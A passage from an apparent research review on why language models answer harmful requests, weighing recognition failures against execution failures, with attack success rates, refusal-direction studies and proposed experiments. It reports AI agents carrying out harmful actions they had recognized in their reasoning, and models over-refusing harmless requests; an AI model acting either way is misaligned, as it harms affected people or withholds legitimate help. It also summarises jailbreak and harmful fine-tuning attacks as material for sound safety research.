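L_customer is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_anchor measures how far the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply have moved from the original model's, averaged over the eight requests. L_refusal is low when the model gives a high probability to each successive word of the standard refusal.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They then measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful coding requests. The rate averaged 52.0% before this training, 95.1% after it, and 23.1% when the training included SafeHold. Models trained with SafeHold thus refused more harmful requests than they had at the start.

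On average, the original models refused 4.3% of harmless XSTest requests and the models trained with SafeHold refused 2.7%, so the improvement does not seem to come from refusing everything. But the models trained without SafeHold refused 59% of the same harmless requests while answering 95.1% of the harmful ones, which is hard to explain and casts some doubt on the measure.

Tian and colleagues present their results as evidence of execution failure. After harmful fine-tuning, three models answered at least 97% of one set of harmful requests, yet probes in their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. However, the researchers trained new probes after the fine-tuning, so the result shows only that the information was still readable. The models could have encoded it differently, in a form that their later layers no longer used.

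There is some evidence that training aimed at refusal can also affect the signal used to measure recognition. Fine-tuning without SafeHold rotated the harmfulness direction by an average of 54° (a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original), and by 72° in Llama 3.2 3B (0.31). With SafeHold, the average rotation was only 20°, even though the method trains only the words of the reply and doesn't use the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that harmful fine-tuning left harmfulness scores almost unchanged.

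A refusal can also fail after it has begun. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the model started to refuse and then supplied harmful content. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the probability of opening with a refusal was above 0.9. A measurement taken just before the reply would miss these failures because it would suggest that the model was about to refuse.

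This helps explain why SafeHold trains on a whole refusal. The attack success rate averaged 23.1% with the full method and 61.7% when the researchers kept the anchor but trained only the first word of the refusal. It was 71.9% with the anchor alone and 43.3% with the full refusal alone.

The method depends heavily on its settings. Both halving and doubling the weight on L_refusal raised the average attack success rate in all five models, so weighting refusal more heavily does not reliably make a model refuse more harmful requests. In DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the attack success rate was 35% at the standard weight, 70% at half and 59% at double.

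### One refusal signal or several

HARC uses one refusal direction at each position, and SafeHold uses one standard refusal. But models refuse for many reasons, including incomplete questions and tasks beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, some related to harm and some not. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly unrelated.

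These directions nevertheless had much the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. When they steered strongly along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal.

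Steering made the model refuse more but did not make it better at choosing what to refuse. Its accuracy was 50% before steering and between 49% and 51.5% afterward. The reported settings were strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, so these figures do not show whether gentler steering would do better. But strengthening refusal is useful only if the increase depends on whether the model recognizes harm.

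In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of the refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories stopped 81%. Elsewhere, the paper describes a much larger effect from removing a safety-related direction, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The gap between 14% and 81% still suggests that when one signal is missing, others can trigger refusal.

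Joad and colleagues explain both results by breaking the activations into many simpler features. Some features were active in most categories of refusal, forming a shared core, while others were specific to a subject or style. A single training target may work if it strengthens the shared core, but that could also make a model refuse requests that are only ambiguous or incomplete. A researcher who measures only one direction could also miss a refusal that depends on other directions. The models they studied had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about models with 70 billion or more.

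### Teaching what is harmful

Another approach is to change what the model learns about harm during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and used the scores to change the training data for 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote moderately harmful text to explain its risks and context. They used the most harmful text as the basis for conversations in which one speaker refuses a request and explains why, and for educational articles about the ethics involved. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to distinguish them from harmless text.

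Before instruction training, the attack success rate was 44% for the model with ordinary pretraining and 11% for the model with safety pretraining. All the models then received the same kind of instruction and safety training, which brought their rates close to zero. A test at that point would have suggested that the change in pretraining made little difference.

The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% with ordinary pretraining but only to 8.4% with safety pretraining. Mathematics problems are unlikely to teach a model that harmful requests are harmless, so the failures after ordinary pretraining may well be failures to act on recognized harm. But the researchers did not measure whether the models recognized harm, and fine-tuning can change a model's internal signals even when the training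 data has nothing to do with harm.

The researchers also added the changes one at a time and measured the attack success rate after the harmless fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethical education | 20.0% |
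| The same, plus tags | About 8% |

The paper's figures show that ethical education lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, less than refusals (8.5) or rewritten text (10.2), although the paper says ethical education brought the largest gain. The tags lowered the rate by about 12 points, though part of this may come from a generation method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only after pretraining, the rate was about 30%.

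Safety pretraining combines lessons about what is harmful with many examples of refusals, so its success does not favor the comprehension view over the execution view. It suggests more strongly that a model retains safe behavior better if it learns that behavior early. The models tested were very small by current standards, and ordinary web text may be enough to teach larger ones to recognize harm.

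### Teaching the policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason over written safety rules before they answer. Chua and colleagues cite it among methods that use reasoning to make models safer. This kind of training could prompt a judgment of harm that the model would otherwise skip, correct a mistaken idea of what the policy allows, or make a refusal more likely once the model has reached the right conclusion.

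Better knowledge of its policy might have helped GPT-oss-20b in the trace where it wrongly decided that the policy allowed an answer, without also making it refuse legitimate requests. But it would not help when a model writes that it must refuse and then answers anyway, because the model has already reached the right conclusion.

Joad and colleagues cite Kim and Kim (2026), who found that training models on explanations of why to refuse, instead of stock refusals, reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. This may be because a stock refusal leaves out which feature of the request justified it, so the model may learn to react to alarming words. An explanation could teach both what is harmful and what the policy forbids, so this result does not separate their effects.

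### Removing the ability to help

Developers can also limit what a model knows how to do, for example through targeted filtering, as described in *Deep Ignorance*. Broader filtering may make a model less safe. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, training only on the safest web text raised the attack success rate by 5 percentage points. They suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. This fits the earlier concern that filtering makes harm harder to recognize. However, their filter removed even mildly sensitive text, so the result is weak evidence against filters that target a narrow body of dangerous knowledge.

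The pruning method of Orgad and colleagues targets harmful answers directly and leaves the knowledge in place. To choose which parameters to set to zero, they calculate a score for each parameter w:

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the model's loss on a set of harmful answers, and it rises as those answers become less likely. A negative score means setting the parameter to zero should raise the loss. The researchers therefore choose from the parameters with the most negative scores.

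Removing parameters chosen using one kind of harmful answer also affected other kinds. For example, removing those that supported answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Harmful answers on different subjects therefore seem to depend partly on the same parameters.

The pruned models refused more often, including some harmless questions about finance, so refusal explains part of the drop in harmful answers. But harmful answers also fell sharply when the researchers disabled refusal, and the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The pruning must therefore have also affected how the models write harmful answers, a step that comes after recognition and refusal.

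Orgad and colleagues also found that instruct models lost less general ability than base models for the same reduction in harmful answers. Across versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during training, this separation between harmful answering and general ability grew gradually, especially after the model was trained on judgments about which replies were better. Safety training may therefore do more than teach a model to refuse when it recognizes harm. But the researchers say that without a controlled experiment, they cannot distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training of any kind.

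### Whether success reveals the fault

Pruning is the clearest example of an intervention that can work without correcting the original fault. It can prevent a harmful answer whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse.

A fall in attack success rate after refusal training also doesn't show whether a model had been failing to recognize harm or failing to act on it. Suppose two models each receive 100 jailbreak prompts and answer 60 of them harmfully. Model A recognizes the harm in all 100, so its 60 failures are execution failures. Model B recognizes the harm in only 40 and refuses those, so its 60 failures are comprehension failures. If training then makes each model refuse 45 of the 60 prompts it used to answer, the attack success rate falls from 60% to 15% in both.

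The two models may differ in how they treat harmless requests. A can base its new refusals on the harm signal it already has. Unless training also improves B's recognition of harm, B must rely on some other feature, such as the wording or format of the prompts, and will then refuse harmless requests that share this feature. An increase in over-refusal after training therefore suggests that the model may be relying on such features because it recognizes harm poorly.

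The reworded prompts in the HARC experiments may be a real case of this. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had a negative harmfulness signal for them, which looks like a comprehension failure. Yet ordinary refusal training cut their harm score from 0.470 to 0.047, slightly below full HARC's 0.060. Over-refusal rose from 10.9% to 23.9%, which suggests that the model learned to refuse more readily. But it may also have learned to recognize the harm in some of the reworded prompts, since SafeHold shows that training on refusals can affect the harmfulness direction.

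Low over-refusal would be better evidence for the execution view if it were measured on harmless requests that resembled the jailbreaks. XSTest mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests because they contain alarming words. A model that refused every request written as code, harmful or not, could still do well on it. XSTest refusals fell in the smaller HARC models, which rules out a general increase in refusal but not an increase limited to requests in the same format as the jailbreaks.

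After training, Qwen2.5 72B refused CoCoNot requests more than five times as often, but its harm score on code prompts stayed above two thirds of the original. This is consistent with training having mostly made the model more inclined to refuse while leaving gaps in what it recognizes as harmful. The results look less like a repaired link between recognition and refusal.

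## Experiments that would confirm or overturn the claim

A fall in harmful answers after training fits all three views, so a useful experiment needs a possible result that at least one view rules out. The table lists four experiments and what each view predicts for them. The cutoffs of one third and two thirds are arbitrary, but researchers should set some cutoffs in advance so that each side can't claim a middling result as support.

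| Experiment | Execution view | Comprehension view | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often the model recognized the harm in requests it answered harmfully | More than two thirds of cases in the largest models | Less than one third, even in the largest models | Between one third and two thirds in the largest models |
| Strengthen recognition and refusal separately | Strengthening refusal prevents most failures, and strengthening recognition prevents few | Strengthening recognition prevents most failures, and strengthening refusal prevents few | Each change prevents many failures that the other does not |
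| Vary model size with the same safety training | Recognition improves, but larger models answer recognized requests about as often as smaller ones | Larger models rarely answer requests they recognize, so most remaining failures are unrecognized | Larger models still answer many recognized and many unrecognized requests |
| Train refusal on some harms, then test it on others | The model refuses new harms but not similar harmless requests | The model keeps answering new harms, or refuses similar harmless requests just as often | The model refuses only the new harms that it recognizes |

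### Counting recognition among harmful replies

Researchers would give the same requests to models of several sizes, keep only the harmful replies, and use two independent methods to measure whether the models recognized the harm in those cases. The filter is needed because average recognition across all requests can hide how often a model recognizes harm when it fails.

*Compositional Unalignment* provides a scoring method that judges recognition and refusal in separate calls to the model Qwen3-VL-32B. A reply shows recognition if it names, describes, alludes to or warns about the specific hazard, even if it then helps. A generic refusal does not count as recognition. Substantive help counts as an answer, with or without caveats. For openly harmful requests, the paper measures safety as the share of replies that both show recognition and refuse. However, it reports neither counts for the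 four combinations of recognition and refusal nor a human check of the two judgments. Both calls also use the same model, so their errors may coincide.

The method works less well for harmful replies, because a model can recognize harm and still help without mentioning the harm. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks whose harm is apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, the agent books a hot-tub session for a client whose record says that she is pregnant and should avoid hot water. One DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on took the harmful action in about 15% of runs. It told the user about the problem in about 5% of those harmful runs, but its reasoning stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of them. A judge that read only the final reply would have counted most of these execution failures as comprehension failures.

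Polite warnings cause the opposite error. A model that adds a disclaimer to every reply on a sensitive subject seems to recognize harm whether or not it judged the request. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often their measure is wrong. Let s be the share of recognized cases that the measure flags, f the share of unrecognized cases that it flags by mistake, and o the share of harmful replies that it flags overall. The true share recognized is then

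r = (o − f) / (s − f)

If o is 60% and s is 90%, r is 62.5% when f is 10% but only 40% when f is 40%. The same value of o can therefore mean that most failures are execution failures or that most are comprehension failures. Harmless requests on the same subjects give an estimate of f. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages of a task and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" for 9% to 15% of harmless tasks if they reasoned first and for 38% to 44% if they did not.

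When asked in this way, models that reasoned flagged 81% to 89% of the harms they went on to carry out, but this is not strong evidence for the execution view because the question came in a separate prompt. The researchers also paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read that fact in an earlier email. The agents did not receive their own reasoning from earlier steps, so they may have recognized a harm and then lost track of it.

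*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found a similar difference inside two phone-operating agents with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Safety-related neurons were much less active when the agents carried out a harmful task than when they judged whether it was harmful. At least one of the two measures of recognition should therefore come from the run that produced the harmful reply.

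The judges must also be about equally accurate at every model size. Researchers often report agreement between judges as κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), two judges of harmful replies had a κ of 0.82 to 1.00 on five open models, but only 0.52 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.63 on Llama 3.2 3B. Refusal can be hard to label even for people. Five annotators for *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that shift power, had an average κ of 0.62, whereas the best automated judge in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reached 0.90 against human labels on XSTest. When Han and colleagues checked their judge against three people on 225 replies, it agreed with them on 93.8% of judgments about whether a reply was unsafe, and its balanced accuracy on whether the model had understood the request was 0.894. Small differences between model sizes could therefore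 come from the judges.

For the requests tested, the execution view fails if both measures put recognition below one third in the largest models, and the comprehension view fails if both put it above two thirds. Researchers should also report results by subject, since compliance in *Unpredictable Safety* ranged from 0% on one labor topic to 84.4% on another.

### Strengthening one step at a time

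The simplest way to improve recognition is to state the hidden harm. Zhou and colleagues added one sentence describing the hazard, either to the email that requested the booking or to the user's instruction, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the agents took the harmful action.

| Model | Hazard not stated | Stated in the email | Stated in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
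| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 57.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 51.9% | 18.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no reasoning | 70.9% | 54.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, reasoning | 17.5% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 81.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 47.3% | 28.4% | 1.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning | 44.9% | 20.7% | 6.4% |
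| Kimi-K3, reasoning | 37.8% | 24.1% | 3.4% |

Stating the hazard in the instruction prevented 76% to 97% of the harmful actions, but putting the same sentence in the email prevented only 11% to 65%. If the sentence worked only by informing the agent, its position should matter little once the agent had read it. A warning in the instruction may also suggest that the user wants the agent to stop, which would strengthen the step from recognition to action. The instruction result is therefore weaker support for the comprehension view than it seems, and the email is the cleaner test of recognition. However, the agents saw the email only as an image and may sometimes have missed the sentence.

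Researchers also need to check that an intervention changed recognition. *Compositional Unalignment* removed directions that separated harmful from harmless image-text combinations with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Before removal, 76.2% of the model's replies to harmful combinations were safe. Removing the directions found by six of the paper's methods lowered that share by 2.5 to 11.7 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5. The paper concludes that recognition does not control refusal, but the test scored replies only for safety and coherence, so the model may still have recognized the harm by other means.

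Strengthening refusal without changing recognition is harder, because simply adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers could instead make the size of the push depend on the model's own harm signal:

h′ = h + β × max(0, c) × v

Here h is the activation just before the reply, v is the refusal direction, c is the harm score at the end of the request, and β sets the strength of the push. The model processes tokens in order, so this edit cannot change how it represented the request. A request with no harm signal receives no push. If the edit turns a harmful answer into a refusal, the model had probably registered the harm, unless c merely tracks alarming subjects. Harmless requests on the same subjects would test whether it does.

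*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tests a simpler edit on 13 selected cases in which a model refused a prompt but not a reworded version of it. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal states on the two prompts and added it while the model processed the reworded one. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. But the added difference may have restored recognition of harm as well as refusal, so the edit does not isolate one step.

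Training could provide another version of this test. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusal statements alone, on reasons for refusing alone, or on both. With between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, training on reasons alone consistently produced the least over-refusal. Reasons seem aimed at helping models recognize harm, and refusal statements at getting them to act on it. But each may affect both, so researchers would need to measure recognition before and after training.

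The execution view, that models recognize harm but don't act on it, is wrong if stating the harm as plain information prevents most failures and the scaled edit prevents few. If models recognize the stated harm but still answer most of the requests, and the scaled edit then makes them refuse, the comprehension view, that they don't recognize harm, is wrong.

### Varying size with the same training

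Researchers could take base models of several sizes from one family, give them the same safety training, and test them on the same requests to measure how often each model recognizes harm and how often it gives a harmful answer. Some recent studies come close, but they do not measure recognition separately from behavior.

*StepSafe* (2026) used the same data and settings to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to decide when to intervene in an agent's actions.

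| Model | Attack success rate | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 33.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 21.7% | 74.8% |

After the shared training, the larger model's advantage in attack success rate shrank from 10.6 to 5.9 percentage points, and the larger model became less useful than the smaller one. Comparisons between released models may therefore exaggerate the effect of size, though a model that monitors agents may behave differently from one that answers requests.

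A finding about model size under one training method may not hold under another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the standard method of training on pairs of better and worse replies with one that introduced the pairs in stages, using three sizes of Qwen3. The advantage of training in stages grew with model size.

A developer could train models of different sizes and keep the safety training fixed. OpenAI did the reverse for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), training two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but different kinds of safety training.

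Outside researchers can do this with public base models such as Qwen2.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They should not rely on the released instruct versions, because a developer may have trained each size differently. This approach still leaves out the largest closed models, and outsiders may not know whether all sizes had the same pretraining data.

This experiment tests the two views by the ratio of execution failures to comprehension failures. If the recognition rate R rises from 60% to 95%, R / (1 − R) rises from 1.5 to 19, a factor of about 13. Execution failures therefore become a larger share unless the rate at which the model answers recognized requests, divided by the rate for unrecognized ones, falls by more than that factor. The execution view fails if comprehension failures are the majority in the largest models, and the comprehension view fails if execution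 failures are a clear majority there.

The main risk is that the same training may affect models of different sizes differently. A fixed set of examples and settings might suit an 8-billion-parameter model but train a much smaller one poorly. Researchers should repeat the comparison with several amounts of training and several runs at each size.

### Harms that safety training did not cover

A model can learn to refuse familiar requests by their wording or format, without understanding the harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shows how a test on familiar data can fail to reveal this. In an experiment with Qwen3 8B, accuracy on familiar data was similar with the standard method (61.0%) and with training in stages (62.1%), but the rate of harmful replies on unfamiliar tests was 58.5% with the standard method and 23.2% with training in stages.

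Outsiders rarely know what data was used in a released model's safety training, but in the size experiment they would choose the data themselves, so they could reserve whole subjects and formats for testing. Each new harmful request would be paired with a harmless one that differed in one relevant fact. If training that contained nothing about the new harms made a model refuse the harmful requests but not the harmless ones, the model must already have been able to tell them apart. This would be strong evidence against the comprehension view. If the model refused both or neither, and separate measures also showed little recognition, the execution view would be wrong for those harms.

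Comparing harmful tasks with their harmless twins also shows how much of a low failure rate comes from general caution. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful tasks but also stopped 20.9% of the harmless ones. It named a risk in 90.3% of harmful tasks and 16.0% of harmless ones, so it was mostly responding to the harm.

Measures of recognition can fail on unfamiliar requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) used a probe to test whether models could read encoded prompts. A standard statistical test supported the probe on fourteen encodings, but the result held for only two after a comparison with text that the model could not possibly decode. Without that control, researchers could have concluded that models understood text they could not read.

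A model may also fail on a new kind of task for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits in their tasks with budget limits, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget limit in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with reasoning. It broke the matching safety limits in 82.3% and 52.6% of runs, respectively. Some apparent execution failures may therefore come from a general difficulty in using facts from earlier screens. Better recognition of harm or a stronger tendency to refuse might not fix that difficulty.
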